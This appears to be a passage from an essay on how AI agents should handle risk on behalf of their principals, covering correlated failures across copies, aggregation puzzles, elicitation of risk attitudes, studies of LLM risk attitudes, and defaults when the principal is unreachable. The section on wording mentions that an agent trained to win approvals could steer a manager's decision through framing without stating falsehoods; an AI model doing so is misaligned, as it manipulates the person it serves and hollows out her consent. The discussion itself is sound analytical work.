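$$3\left[\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^2\right] \approx 3.09,$$

which is more than three. So this planner becomes bold at the third rescue. If the chance of success is 34%, it takes about 1,600. Samuelson's objection therefore rules out the designer's preference only for people whose caution takes a particular form, like the manager with exponential utility who never accepts the fast route however often it is repeated.

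### Copies that fail together

The assumption that the rescues are independent is much more doubtful. Copies of one model have the same training and often use the same tools, so whatever makes one fail may make them all fail. If a single hidden fact determines the outcome of every rescue at the second kind of accident, the risky policy saves 300 people half the time and nobody the other half. The average is still 150, but the chance of saving fewer than 100 rises from 0.04% to 50%. The designer then faces the single choice again, with every number multiplied by a hundred.

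Even a small shared risk changes the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a software flaw that makes every attempt fail, and that without the flaw, attempts succeed often enough to keep the overall average at 150. The chance of doing worse than the safe policy is then at least 10%, however many choices the system makes.

The records example shows what this does to a cautious developer. Suppose the developer has the same risk function as the cautious manager, with $k = 2$, but applies it to the total bill for $n$ firms. With independent faults, and $n$ large, the fast route is as bad as a sure total of roughly

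$$1{,}800\,n + 5{,}400\sqrt{n/\pi}$$

pounds. The first term is the expected bill and the second is the extra weight on bad luck, which grows more slowly than the number of firms. For 1,000 firms this comes to about £1.9 million, against £2 million for the careful route.

| Gamble judged with $k = 2$ | Fast route, as a sure cost per firm | Careful route, per firm |
|---|---|---|
| One manager's own bill | £3,420 | £2,000 |
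| Total for 1,000 firms, independent faults | about £1,900 | £2,000 |
| Total for 1,000 firms, all fail or none do | £3,420 | £2,000 |

The developer is exactly as cautious as the managers, but if faults are independent, it picks the route that every manager would refuse. It agrees with them if the faults occur together.

Repetition doesn't protect against a wrong estimate either. If every copy estimates the chance of a fault at 10% and it is really 30%, an expected saving of £200,000 over 1,000 moves becomes an expected loss of £3.4 million. One manager acting on that estimate might still come out ahead, but a developer that applies it everywhere will almost certainly lose money.

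One advantage of shared failures is that the developer can learn from the first. Suppose all 1,000 firms would use the all-or-nothing tool, which nobody can test without moving a whole archive. If one firm goes first and the others switch to the careful route after a fault, the expected total cost is 0.1 × (£18,000 + 999 × £2,000), or about £200,000. If all the firms go at once, it is £1.8 million. A risk that is irreducible for one manager can therefore be reducible for the developer. The firm that goes first bears the risk for everyone else, so the developer should ask its manager for permission and could offer to pay for the repair.

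### People who never receive the average

Even if the faults are independent, no firm pays the average bill of £1,800. About 900 firms pay nothing and about 100 pay £18,000. The developer can point to a total saving of around £200,000, but that doesn't help a manager who has an £18,000 bill and would gladly have paid £2,000 to avoid it.

Where the loss is money, people can share it. The developer could charge each firm £1,900 for the fast route and promise to repair any fault at its own expense. Even a very cautious manager should prefer paying £1,900 for certain to paying £2,000 for certain. The developer would expect to make £100 per move, and over 10,000 independent moves it would have only about a 3% chance of losing money. The managers would benefit from pooling the risk across many moves without becoming less cautious.

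Health can't be shared in this way. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions* (Thoma 2025) compares two equally expensive treatments for the same condition. One gives each patient two extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in perfect health. The other has a 50% chance of giving five and otherwise gives none. The risky treatment has the higher average, 2.5, and with 1,000 patients whose results are independent, it is practically certain to produce more QALYs in total. Yet every patient might prefer the certain two, and a risk-neutral health authority would still fund the risky treatment.

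Allowing for risk aversion can also change how real treatments rank. Thoma cites a 1997 comparison of surgery with "watchful waiting" for an enlarged prostate. For an otherwise healthy 70-year-old man, surgery had higher expected QALYs, but waiting did better once the model allowed for mild to moderate risk aversion. Thoma argues that analysts have no good justification for giving policy-makers only risk-neutral figures.

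This seems to conflict with the rescue case, where the same large numbers were a reason for neutrality. The cases differ in who faces a spread of outcomes. Suppose one person is trapped at the first accident and three at the second, and none of the four knew beforehand where they would be. Sending the team to the first accident gives each of them a 25% chance of being saved, and sending it to the second gives each a 37.5% chance. Since each either lives or dies, a cautious person and a bold one would both want the higher chance. In the lane change, the three people at risk have an average chance of dying of 0.1% if the car stays in its lane and about 0.07% if it changes lanes. In both of Thoma's cases, it is the coordinator or the driver who is cautious, and the people in danger would have no reason to share that caution unless they already knew which position they were in.

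I would therefore be a mistake to treat every cautious judgement about a single case as an attitude that a designer ought to respect.

 

Scientific American's *Which Flu Risk Would You Take?* describes a study in which 2,400 people played a patient, a parent, a physician or a medical director setting guidelines for many patients. They imagined a flu with a 10% chance of causing death and a vaccine with a 5% chance of being fatal. People were more likely to refuse the vaccine, the riskier choice, for themselves than for others. If the vaccine works, no attitude to risk justifies refusing it, because refusing doubles the chance of death. A designer who based a system on the choices people made for themselves would therefore repeat their mistake.

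### When what everyone wants is certain to turn out worse

The conflict is sharper when the bolder policy is certain to do better, not just almost certain as in the cases so far. Suppose ten firms are moving their records, and exactly one of the ten archives will suffer a fault on the fast route, but nobody can find out which. Each manager faces the usual 10% chance of an £18,000 bill. If all ten take the fast route, the total is certain to be £18,000, compared with £20,000 if they all take the careful route. Ten managers with $k = 2$ all prefer the careful route, so a developer that gives them what they want chooses the policy that is sure to cost £2,000 more.

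Two plausible principles conflict when a system acts for many people. Ex ante Pareto requires choosing a policy for the group if everyone affected prefers it before the outcome is known. Statewise dominance requires ranking one policy at least as high as another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case. Blessenohl, Nebel and Nissan-Rozen all published results relevant to this conflict in 2020. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* explains that versions of ex ante Pareto that respect people's non-neutral attitudes to risk are incompatible with always preferring the gamble that is sure to turn out better.

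One reply is that £18,000 for one firm may be worse than £2,000 for each of ten, even though the total is lower. Anyone who cares about equality could then deny that the fast route turns out better. But Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, notes that a preference for equality brings its own conflict between rationality and the Pareto principle. The reply also fails in an example from Mogensen, who builds on work by Nebel, Bradley and Blessenohl. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, receive these prizes in millions of dollars:

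| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea 1, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 1 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 1 |
| F | Afryea 1, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 1, Beom-seok 5 | Afryea 1, Beom-seok 0 |

Whichever ticket is drawn, E and F give out the same two prizes and differ at most in who gets which, so inequality is also the same. But Afryea is choosing between Allais's certain $1 million and his gamble, while Beom-seok is choosing between Allais's two small chances of winning. If both have the preferences that are common in those choices, both prefer F.

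If F gave Afryea slightly less welfare on every ticket, say by 0.5% of what $1 million is worth to her, both people would still prefer it. With the risk function and prize values used earlier for the Allais choices, F would be worth 0.995 to her and E only 0.9901. But on every ticket, F would then give the same pair of results as E, except that one would be slightly lower. Respecting both people's attitudes would therefore mean choosing an option that is certain to turn out worse.

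There are ways to reconcile ex ante Pareto with dominance, but they have drawbacks. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, suggests giving up the idea that welfare is all that matters in an outcome. In his example, one medicine will fully cure one of two patients and leave the other ill, with an even chance of either being cured. A second medicine will half-cure both. Ex ante Pareto favours the first medicine if both patients like risk, and the second if both dislike it. These verdicts fit with dominance only if the same levels of health can make an outcome better or worse depending on what the patients wanted.

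Cibinel then proves that theories of this kind either fail to respect the value of welfare in an important way or give some people's welfare priority over others' because of their attitudes to risk, even when nothing is uncertain. It would be strange, for example, to decide which of two equally ill patients gets the only dose of a reliable drug by asking which of them is more cautious. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* reports similarly that no criterion can combine rationality, respect for individual preferences and a rule that risk attitudes don't count in riskless situations. An earlier paper by Cibinel, *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), offers a different way out of Blessenohl's dilemma, based on the complaints that people could make about a choice.

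How much these examples count against deference depends on why the developer defers. They are a serious problem if it follows people's risk attitudes because that is supposed to produce better results. Mogensen concludes that anyone who strictly prefers F must care about something other than how good the outcomes are. A developer that defers because the choice belongs to the managers already cares about something else. Each of the ten managers is entitled to spend £2,000 of her firm's money on safety, whether or not ten such decisions produce the best total. The developer should still tell them that they could split the single £18,000 bill and pay £1,800 each for certain, which all ten would presumably prefer.

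### Using the average attitude

Authority is less helpful when people disagree and there can be only one policy. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* summarises a 2021 proposal by Scharding, who argues that honouring each person's risk attitude would be unworkable for public risks. She proposes that such a risk is justifiable if and only if someone with the population's average risk attitude would accept it.

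Suppose one policy must cover 1,000 managers, some neutral about risk ($k = 1$) and the rest cautious ($k = 2$), and it uses their average $k$. If half are cautious, the average is 1.5 and the fast route is as bad as a sure cost of about £2,630, so everyone takes the careful route. If only 5% are cautious, the average is 1.05 and the equivalent sure cost is about £1,885, so everyone takes the fast route. The policy switches to the careful route when about 12% are cautious. At 15%, a small minority would therefore decide for everyone, because the neutral managers prefer the fast route by only £200 and the cautious ones dislike it much more. Using the median $k$ would instead let the neutral managers decide until half of the managers were cautious.

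Neither result is obviously unfair, but "the average attitude" doesn't specify which to use, or which gamble the attitude applies to. If all 1,000 managers have $k = 2$, so does the average manager. That attitude favours the careful route when applied to one firm's bill, but the fast route when applied to the total with independent faults. Scharding's proposal is useful for handling disagreement between people, but each person's prospects and the total can favour different routes even when everyone has the same risk attitude.

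### Personal settings or a common one

A developer could let each user choose how cautious their copy of an agent should be, making each user the principal for their own copy. Thoma gives two main reasons for this. First, reasonable people disagree about risk, so a company or government that wants to stay neutral can leave the choice to individuals. Second, if users are held responsible for what their agents do, it seems unfair to judge them by choices that make sense only for all the copies taken together. Users are also closer to the harm, since they decide whether to use the agent and may have to live with the memory of an accident.

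Under a common setting, the principal is whoever is entitled to set the policy. Thoma's high-level agents include both designers and regulators, but they have different claims to that role. A developer has power over the firms' gambles because it wrote the software and controls every copy, but the money at stake belongs to the firms. A regulator can at least claim to act for the public. Thoma warns that a common setting would give governments or technology companies control over choices that people used to make separately, and that agents would sometimes act against considered human judgement.

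She also doubts that the two sides can simply share responsibility. It seems unfair to blame the designer for the total number of deaths when cautious users' cars almost certainly raise it, or to blame a user for a gamble she would have refused when the designer makes every car risk-neutral. A designer could try to choose as each user would without giving users any control, but would then probably have to bear most of the responsibility.

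Personal settings are better for the records because each firm bears its own loss, one manager's choice doesn't affect another's odds, and a cautious manager bears the drawbacks of her caution herself. The managers have chosen to accept the worse total. The developer can improve it by telling them how the fast route performs over many moves and by offering to insure them.

They work poorly for the lane change. The car's passenger is safe either way, and she can't consent to a risk on behalf of the pedestrian or the people in the other car. A setting that let her avoid killing two people, but led to more deaths on average, would put others at greater risk to satisfy her caution. There is a strong case here for a common rule that minimises expected deaths, and a public body answerable to everyone on the road is a better principal than either the driver or the manufacturer.

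Some gambles are shared by several people, and individual risk settings cannot resolve them. *What we together risk* (2021) describes a couple deciding whether to move from Bristol to Paris. They agree about how good each possible life there would be and how likely it is, but one of them is more averse to risk and wants to stay, and they must move or stay together. Two departments that share an archive would face the same problem if one manager wanted a careful approach and the other a fast one. An agent working for both has no single risk attitude to follow, so it should put the choice to them jointly, or to whoever in the firm has the authority to decide between them.

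## Finding out the principal's risk attitude, and acting without it

Even an agent with only one principal has to find out how she feels about risk. The manager in the examples so far has had a $k$ of 1 or 2, but no real manager knows her own $k$. Economists and psychologists have several methods for measuring risk attitudes, and an agent could use any of them, but these methods often give different results for the same person.

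### Price lists

One of the best-known methods for measuring risk attitudes is a list of ten choices that the economists Holt and Laury published in 2002. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce it in a review of methods that AI developers might use. Each row offers a choice between Option A, which pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B, which pays either $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth, in steps of ten percentage points. Option A is safer because its two prizes are close together.

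In row 4, A is worth 0.4 × $2.00 + 0.6 × $1.60 = $1.76 on average, and B is worth $1.60. In row 5, A is worth $1.80 and B about $1.98. A risk-neutral person therefore picks A in the first four rows and then switches to B, while a cautious person switches later.

The row where someone switches gives a range for her $k$. If she values money linearly and $p$ is the chance of the higher prize, A is worth $1.60 + 0.40\,p^k$ and B is worth $0.10 + 3.75\,p^k$. She prefers B when

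$$p^k > \frac{1.50}{3.35} \approx 0.448.$$

Someone with $k = 2$ switches at row 7, since $0.6^2$ is only 0.36 but $0.7^2$ is 0.49. Each range of $k$ also implies a range of sure costs she would find as bad as the fast route.

| First row where she picks B | Her $k$ | Fast route, as a sure cost | Her route at £2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 to 0.88 | £1,220 to £1,590 | fast |
| 5 | 0.88 to 1.16 | £1,590 to £2,070 | either |
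| 6 | 1.16 to 1.57 | £2,070 to £2,750 | careful |
| 7 | 1.57 to 2.25 | £2,750 to £3,800 | careful |

A manager who looks risk-neutral on this list could prefer either route, because the preferred route changes at a $k$ of about 1.12. More rows would narrow the range, but people already find the list demanding.

Depending on the condition, 56–81% of Holt and Laury's subjects were risk-averse, 13–29% were neutral and 6–15% were risk-loving. Subjects were more cautious with real money than with hypothetical prizes. They also became more cautious as the real prizes grew, whereas the size of hypothetical prizes made little difference. So if the agent asks the manager what she would do in a hypothetical case, her answer may well be bolder than her real choice would be.

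The effect of larger prizes is also a problem for $k$. Multiplying all the prizes by the same number doesn't change the condition for preferring B, so someone who values money linearly and has a fixed $k$ should switch at the same row whatever the stakes. Holt and Laury's subjects switched at different rows when the stakes changed. A $k$ measured with prizes under $4 could therefore understate how much the manager dislikes a chance of an £18,000 bill.

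The agent could avoid this by asking about the actual gamble. It could keep the chance of a fault at 10% and its cost at £18,000, and ask whether she would pay £1,500, £2,500 or £3,500 for the careful route. The price at which she changes her answer is her certainty equivalent, so the agent doesn't have to estimate $k$. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly suggest that a travel assistant should ask about layovers and missed flights instead of abstract lotteries.

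### General questions and past choices

A much simpler method is to ask people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe research by Dohmen and others on a representative sample of about 22,000 Germans, where these ratings gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's overall willingness to take risks. Reports about smoking, traffic offences and choice of occupation were also informative and helped predict what people did in experiments with real payoffs. People are less reliable when they recall particular decisions, because they forget the alternatives and like to present themselves well.

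A manager who answers 4 is probably more cautious than one who answers 6, but neither answer shows whether she would pay £2,000 for the careful route. In another of Dohmen's questions, which looks more precise, people imagined winning €100,000 and chose how much to put into an asset that was equally likely to double or halve. For someone who values money linearly, each euro invested is worth $0.5 + 1.5 \times 0.5^k$, so she should invest everything if her $k$ is below about 1.58 and nothing if it is above. An answer of €40,000 doesn't fit any $k$, so her caution must have some other source, such as a curved utility function.

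An agent could instead study the manager's past choices. An investment assistant with access to her trading app would see the same kind of choices it will make for her. But it might not see which alternatives she considered, and it could read a preference into a choice she never thought about.

Past choices can also be uninformative even when the agent understands them. Suppose the manager paid £2,000 for the careful route in all thirty of last year's moves, each with the usual 10% risk. This suggests that her $k$ is above 1.12, but she would have made the same choices with a $k$ of 1.2 or 2. The agent would learn nothing more from a thirty-first move at the same price. Once the agent starts choosing the routes itself, the firm's new records will contain its choices instead of the manager's, so it can't keep learning from hers.

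Developers could also base the default on averages for groups of people. Some studies find that women are more risk-averse than men on average, although others dispute this. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that such a default would stereotype people and spread its errors unevenly. It would be odd for an agent to choose the careful route for a manager because of her sex when it could have asked her.

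### How poorly the methods agree

People are much more cautious when selling lottery tickets than when buying them. They also behave differently when choosing between two gambles than when pricing each one. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a 2014 review in which Holt and Laury found little evidence that people's risk attitudes in one experimental task correlate with their attitudes in another. The review also found that behavior in the tasks did little to explain how people describe their risk-taking in ordinary life.

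The most troubling result in that review is that even the ranking of subjects changes with the method. The manager might score as more cautious than her finance director on one test and less cautious on another. An agent could correct for tests that all exaggerated caution by the same amount, but rescaling the scores would not reconcile tests that rank people in different orders.

Attitudes also vary with the subject. Dohmen and colleagues asked about risk in general and in areas such as driving, health, careers and money. The correlations between areas were about 0.5, so someone's attitude in one area accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in another. A single underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation, which suggests that people do have a general willingness to take risks. But an agent that knows the manager's attitude to risk when driving still knows fairly little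 about her attitude to risk with repair bills.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore recommend against relying on hypothetical lotteries. They would start with the 0 to 10 question and sort users into five broad classes, each with its own ready-made agent. A traveller in the most cautious class would arrive six hours before an international flight, one in the middle class three hours before, and one in the boldest class one hour before. The agent could then adjust to the user's feedback separately in each area of life, without applying what it learned about her investments to her health. They expect this to work better than learning alone, but they haven't tested it.

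Broad classes may be good enough for airports, where an extra half hour seldom matters. They are less useful for the records, because managers on both sides of $k = 1.12$ could easily belong to the same class. Someone also has to decide how risky each action is. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest, among other things, that the most cautious agent should judge an action by the worst 5% quantile of its outcomes. If this means the outcome at the 5% mark, that agent would ignore a 4% chance of a fault, even if the repair would cost millions.

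These methods can give an agent a reasonable starting point and help it notice which gambles to ask about, but they are too crude to settle a close choice for her.

### Risk attitudes in language models

An agent's own habits also matter, since it may fall back on them when it hasn't worked out what its principal would want. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* compared six models with 100 people on the drone, triage and investment tasks. In each task, they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. Comparing decisions at the same danger rating helps distinguish a model that fails to detect a risk from one that detects it and accepts it.

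Most of the models were consistent. Among trials with similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time on average, and Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time. Five of the six models also kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the others, which was not statistically significant. Leaving out the one model that breaks the pattern makes the order look more stable than it is, especially when there are only six models.

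There are other reasons for doubt. The models rated the drone's danger after each flight, so a bad flight could have affected the rating. The triage task penalised underestimating a patient's urgency more heavily than overestimating it, so even a risk-neutral model should have leaned towards caution. The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did, but a sample of six will usually cover a narrower range than a sample of a hundred. Finally, the tests rank the models without giving them anything like a $k$, so nobody could use the results to predict which route a model would take with the records.

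Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried to give six small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a chosen risk attitude. Telling a model to be bold or cautious moved its answers to a 13-item financial questionnaire in the intended direction. One version of Qwen2.5 scored 22.7 by default, 44.6 with bold prompts and 15.9 with cautious ones.

Making the models match a particular attitude was harder. Wang and colleagues picked six target utility functions, used each to generate choices between pairs of lotteries, and tested whether the models could predict its choices on new pairs. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt didn't help, but training the models further on such examples (fine-tuning) did. Of the two fine-tuning methods, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the target's choice over the alternative, usually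 worked better. Models trained this way matched 85–98% of the target's choices. Even a perfect copy would have matched only 94–100%, because the targets chose partly at random.

The trained attitudes didn't transfer well beyond finance. On a questionnaire covering several areas of life, the models differed most in financial risk-taking and much less in health, ethical, social and recreational risks, presumably because they were trained only on financial lotteries. All six target attitudes also multiplied the value of each outcome by its plain probability, so none could represent a manager who weights probabilities with $k = 2$. Larger models might learn more from examples in a prompt than these did.

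For an important choice, however, an agent doesn't need training in the manager's risk attitude. If it has a rough idea of her certainty equivalent, it can do the arithmetic. Training matters more for the many small choices that no one stops to calculate.

### Asking, agreeing limits, or predicting

An agent could ask the manager about every gamble, agree limits with her in advance, or learn her attitude and apply it without asking. Suppose half of all managers are neutral ($k = 1$), half are cautious ($k = 2$), and the agent can tell which kind it has 90% of the time. A mistake costs a neutral manager £200 and a cautious one £1,420 by her own weighting, or £810 on average. Acting on the prediction therefore costs an average of 0.1 × £810 = £81 a move compared with always choosing correctly. Always taking the careful route costs an average of £100, because it is wrong only for the neutral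 half. Predicting the manager's attitude with 90% accuracy thus saves just £19 a move compared with always taking the careful route.

If each interruption costs £20 of the manager's time, asking is much cheaper than predicting. The prediction would have to be right about 97.5% of the time to do as well. For a choice with only £5 at stake, though, asking would cost more than any mistake, and the agent should use its best guess.

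When similar choices recur, agreed limits are usually better than either. The manager needn't mention her risk attitude to set one. If the careful route costs £2,000, she only has to decide how high the chance of a fault can be before she would rather pay:

| Cost of a repair | Highest acceptable chance, $k = 1$ | Highest acceptable chance, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| £6,000 | 33% | 18% |
| £18,000 | 11% | 5.7% |
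| £54,000 | 3.7% | 1.9% |

Limiting the probability alone would be a mistake, because the cautious manager accepts a 5% chance when a repair costs £18,000 but not when it costs £54,000. She may also want to cap her total possible loss over a month, since standing consent can cover a series of gambles.

For an £18,000 repair, the manager could tell the agent to take the fast route if the chance of a fault is below about 4.5%, pay for the careful route if it is above 11.1%, and ask her in between. A risk-neutral person would take the careful route above 11.1%, while someone at Buchak's limit of reasonable caution, a $k$ of about 2.6, would still take the fast route below about 4.5%. The agent would then interrupt her only when her attitude to risk could change the choice, assuming she doesn't like risk for its own sake.

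The tasks people delegate are a poor guide to these limits. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 undergraduates sixteen tasks in a web application for managing posts and users. Some students could use only the ordinary interface. Others also had an AI assistant, and some of those were told to rely on it as much as possible. The tasks included reading, creating, editing and deleting data, and deletion is usually the hardest to undo. The study found no significant link between the type of task and whether students delegated it. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant.

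The students had little to lose, since the posts and users weren't theirs, and failing to find a link in a small study doesn't prove there isn't one. But the result is a reason not to assume that a manager who delegates a job has considered and accepted its risks. It also suggests that no single rate of asking will suit everyone.

Asking about everything may also lead the manager to stop reading the requests. If she clicks "approve" on forty routine requests a day, she may approve the forty-first without reading it, even if it mentions an £18,000 bill. The agent would then have her approval without her having accepted the gamble. In one way this is worse than not asking, because everyone will think she agreed. A single limit that she has thought about protects her better than approving many requests she hasn't read. For the gambles that still need a decision, the agent could ask "careful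 or fast?" with no default answer, so that she has to read at least enough to choose.

### How the wording can change the answer

Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's answers depend on whether a question describes outcomes as gains or losses, and on the reference point people use. The order of the options and the range of figures on a list may matter too. An agent that asks the manager about a gamble has to choose some wording, and her answer may depend on it.

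Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, shows how this could happen. It assumes that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses matter more. With the parameters that Wang and colleagues used for one of their targets, a change of $x$ pounds has the value

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for a gain} \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for a loss.} \end{cases}$$

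Suppose the agent writes, "The move is normally free, but you can pay £2,000 to avoid a one in ten chance of an £18,000 repair." The manager's reference point is now paying nothing. The careful route is a certain loss, which she values at about −1,808. She values the fast route at 0.1 × −12,497, or about −1,250, so she takes it.

Suppose the agent instead writes, "You have £2,000 in the budget for this move. The fast route will probably save all of it, but there is a one-in-ten chance of going £16,000 over." If she treats the £2,000 as already spent, the careful route has a value of 0. The fast route offers a 90% chance of gaining £2,000 and a 10% chance of losing £16,000, which is worth 723 − 1,127 = −404. She takes the careful route, although the possible bills are the same as before.

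Not every manager would choose differently under the two wordings. The calculation takes the 10% at face value, but people often give small probabilities extra weight. A manager who treated the chance of a fault as more than about 14.5% would choose the careful route under either wording. Still, the example shows that an agent could steer a manager to a particular answer without telling her anything false. An agent whose training rewarded getting approvals might learn to do this without anyone intending it.

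No wording is perfectly neutral, because any description of a cost needs a reference point. The agent can at least state the total cost of each outcome and describe the choice both ways. If the manager's answer changes, the agent should tell her so and let her consider which answer she stands by. If the agent chose the wording that suits its own attitude to risk, or its developer's cautious default, it would take the decision away from her while appearing to leave it with her.

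### When nobody can ask her

Sometimes the manager is unreachable, has left no instructions, and has never revealed her attitude to risk. Buchak's rule for these cases, as Mogensen quotes it, is to assume that the person has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". If the agent knows that her attitude is different, it should use that instead.

Buchak gives the example of an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice will do nothing for a spasm and will slightly ease a pulled muscle. Someone could reasonably choose heat or ice for himself, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

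Buchak contrasts this with buying him an ice cream when you don't know which flavour he likes. If most people prefer chocolate, that is a good reason to buy chocolate. But she doesn't think most people's willingness to risk the heat is a good enough reason to use it on him when a sizeable minority would refuse.

She defends the difference by arguing that worse results need more justification. If the heat causes intense pain, he can ask why you didn't use ice, and "it might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible. If the ice leaves him in moderate pain, "it might have been a pulled muscle, and heat would have been agony" sounds like a good answer. The rule isn't based only on the worst case, because he could also fairly complain if you refused a large benefit to avoid a tiny risk.

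A risk-neutral critic can reply that the size of each loss already accounts for this, since the calculation counts intense pain as worse than moderate pain. Buchak needs the further claim that someone in a worse position has a stronger complaint even about a loss of the same size. Many people find that plausible, but it is close to what a risk-averse person already believes, so it probably won't persuade someone who doesn't share the intuition.

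Under the rule, the agent should take the careful route with the records, since someone with a $k$ of about 2.6 would pay up to £4,290 to avoid the gamble. An agent that simply averaged over the attitudes the manager might have would also take the careful route, unless it was fairly sure that she was risk-neutral.

If the agent is 95% sure of the manager's attitude, averaging favours the fast route, but Buchak's rule still favours the careful one unless being 95% sure counts as knowing her attitude. The two approaches also differ if the careful route costs £4,000. Neither a neutral manager nor one with a $k$ of 2 would pay that much, but under Buchak's rule the agent should pay it on behalf of a stranger.

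A lot therefore depends on how much evidence counts as knowledge, and the methods above rarely give more than an estimate. If the standard is strict, the agent will treat nearly everyone as extremely cautious. A sensible compromise is to use the most cautious attitude that fits the evidence. For instance, if the manager once switched at row 7 of Holt and Laury's list, the agent could assume a $k$ of 2.25 and pay up to about £3,800. Buchak's framework may allow something like this, since Buchak (2026) describes a general schema for taking risks on behalf of others that can be completed in several ways.

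Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis about regulating AI in medicine, makes the default depend on how often the choice arises and how many people it affects. When patients' attitudes are unknown and the choice is rare, a decision-maker may use any reasonable attitude if few people are affected but must avoid risk if many are. When the choice is frequent, the decision-maker must maximise expected utility. This would allow either route for a single move. But an agent may make one move for each of 1,000 firms. The choice is then rare for each firm but frequent for the developer, so someone would first have to decide whose choice it is.

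Mogensen mostly objects to Buchak's extension of the rule to decisions about climate change, which she bases on the fact that nobody knows the risk attitudes of future people. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that, for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, an extreme enough version of the rule could even favour human extinction over the risk of a terrible future. Mogensen replies that respecting people's risk attitudes requires considering each person's own prospects, and that someone who may never exist has no well-defined prospects. This objection doesn't apply to the manager, because she already exists.

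If anything, Mogensen's discussion supports deferring to the principal. He points out that paternalists usually think they know better than the person they overrule. Someone who imposes their own risk attitude while admitting that the other person's is just as reasonable lacks even that justification.

### When waiting is also a gamble

An agent that can't reach the manager may also take a risk by waiting for her, even if waiting seems cautious. Suppose she is on a long flight and the old storage system has begun to fail. Only the fast route can finish tonight, and it carries its usual 10% chance of an £18,000 repair. If the agent waits and the system collapses overnight, replacing the records will cost £50,000. If the system survives, the manager can choose either route in the morning.

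A neutral manager would then choose the fast route, and a cautious one would pay £2,000 for the careful route. Taking this into account, acting and waiting are as bad as the following sure costs:

| Option | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k \approx 2.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route tonight | £1,800 | £3,420 | £4,290 |
| Wait, 1% chance of collapse | £2,280 | £2,955 | £3,230 |
| Wait, 2% chance of collapse | £2,760 | £3,900 | £4,440 |

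Under Buchak's rule, the agent should wait if the chance of collapse is 1%. At 2% it should take the fast route immediately, and all three managers would agree. For someone at the limit of reasonable caution, the switch from waiting to acting comes at about 1.9%. The rule doesn't favour inaction as such, and an agent that always waited for approval could take the bigger gamble.

The manager hasn't consented to either gamble. If the agent waits and the system survives, she can still make the decision herself. That is a good reason to wait when the figures are close, but a poor one when the risk of collapse is 20%. She would probably be astonished if the agent let her records be lost to preserve her right to choose how to move them.

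The rule is harder to defend when every option is bad. *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (Hecht, 2021) argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for another person even if it has a lower expected value. Hecht thinks the difficulty is finding a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turns out. Such a justification seems easiest to find when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options.

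Suppose the old system has already collapsed, and the agent must act tonight to save anything. It can pay £15,000 to have the records rebuilt from paper. Or it can try a repair with a 20% chance of costing nothing and an 80% chance of costing £20,000, for an average cost of £16,000. Both risk neutrality and Buchak's rule favour rebuilding. Hecht's view might allow the repair, because it offers the only chance of avoiding a large loss.

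Some of the appeal of such gambles has nothing to do with risk attitudes. If a £15,000 bill would close the firm just as surely as a £20,000 one, the repair is the only option that could save it, and even a risk-neutral manager would want the agent to try it. The case supports Hecht's claim only if the extra £5,000 still matters in proportion to its size. The agent would then be accepting a worse average outcome on a stranger's behalf for a small chance of a better one, and four times out of five it would have a failed repair to explain. Without some sign that the manager likes long shots, it should probably pay for the rebuild.

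The agent could avoid most of these dilemmas by asking her, before she boards, who else can decide for the firm and how much the agent may risk if nobody answers.
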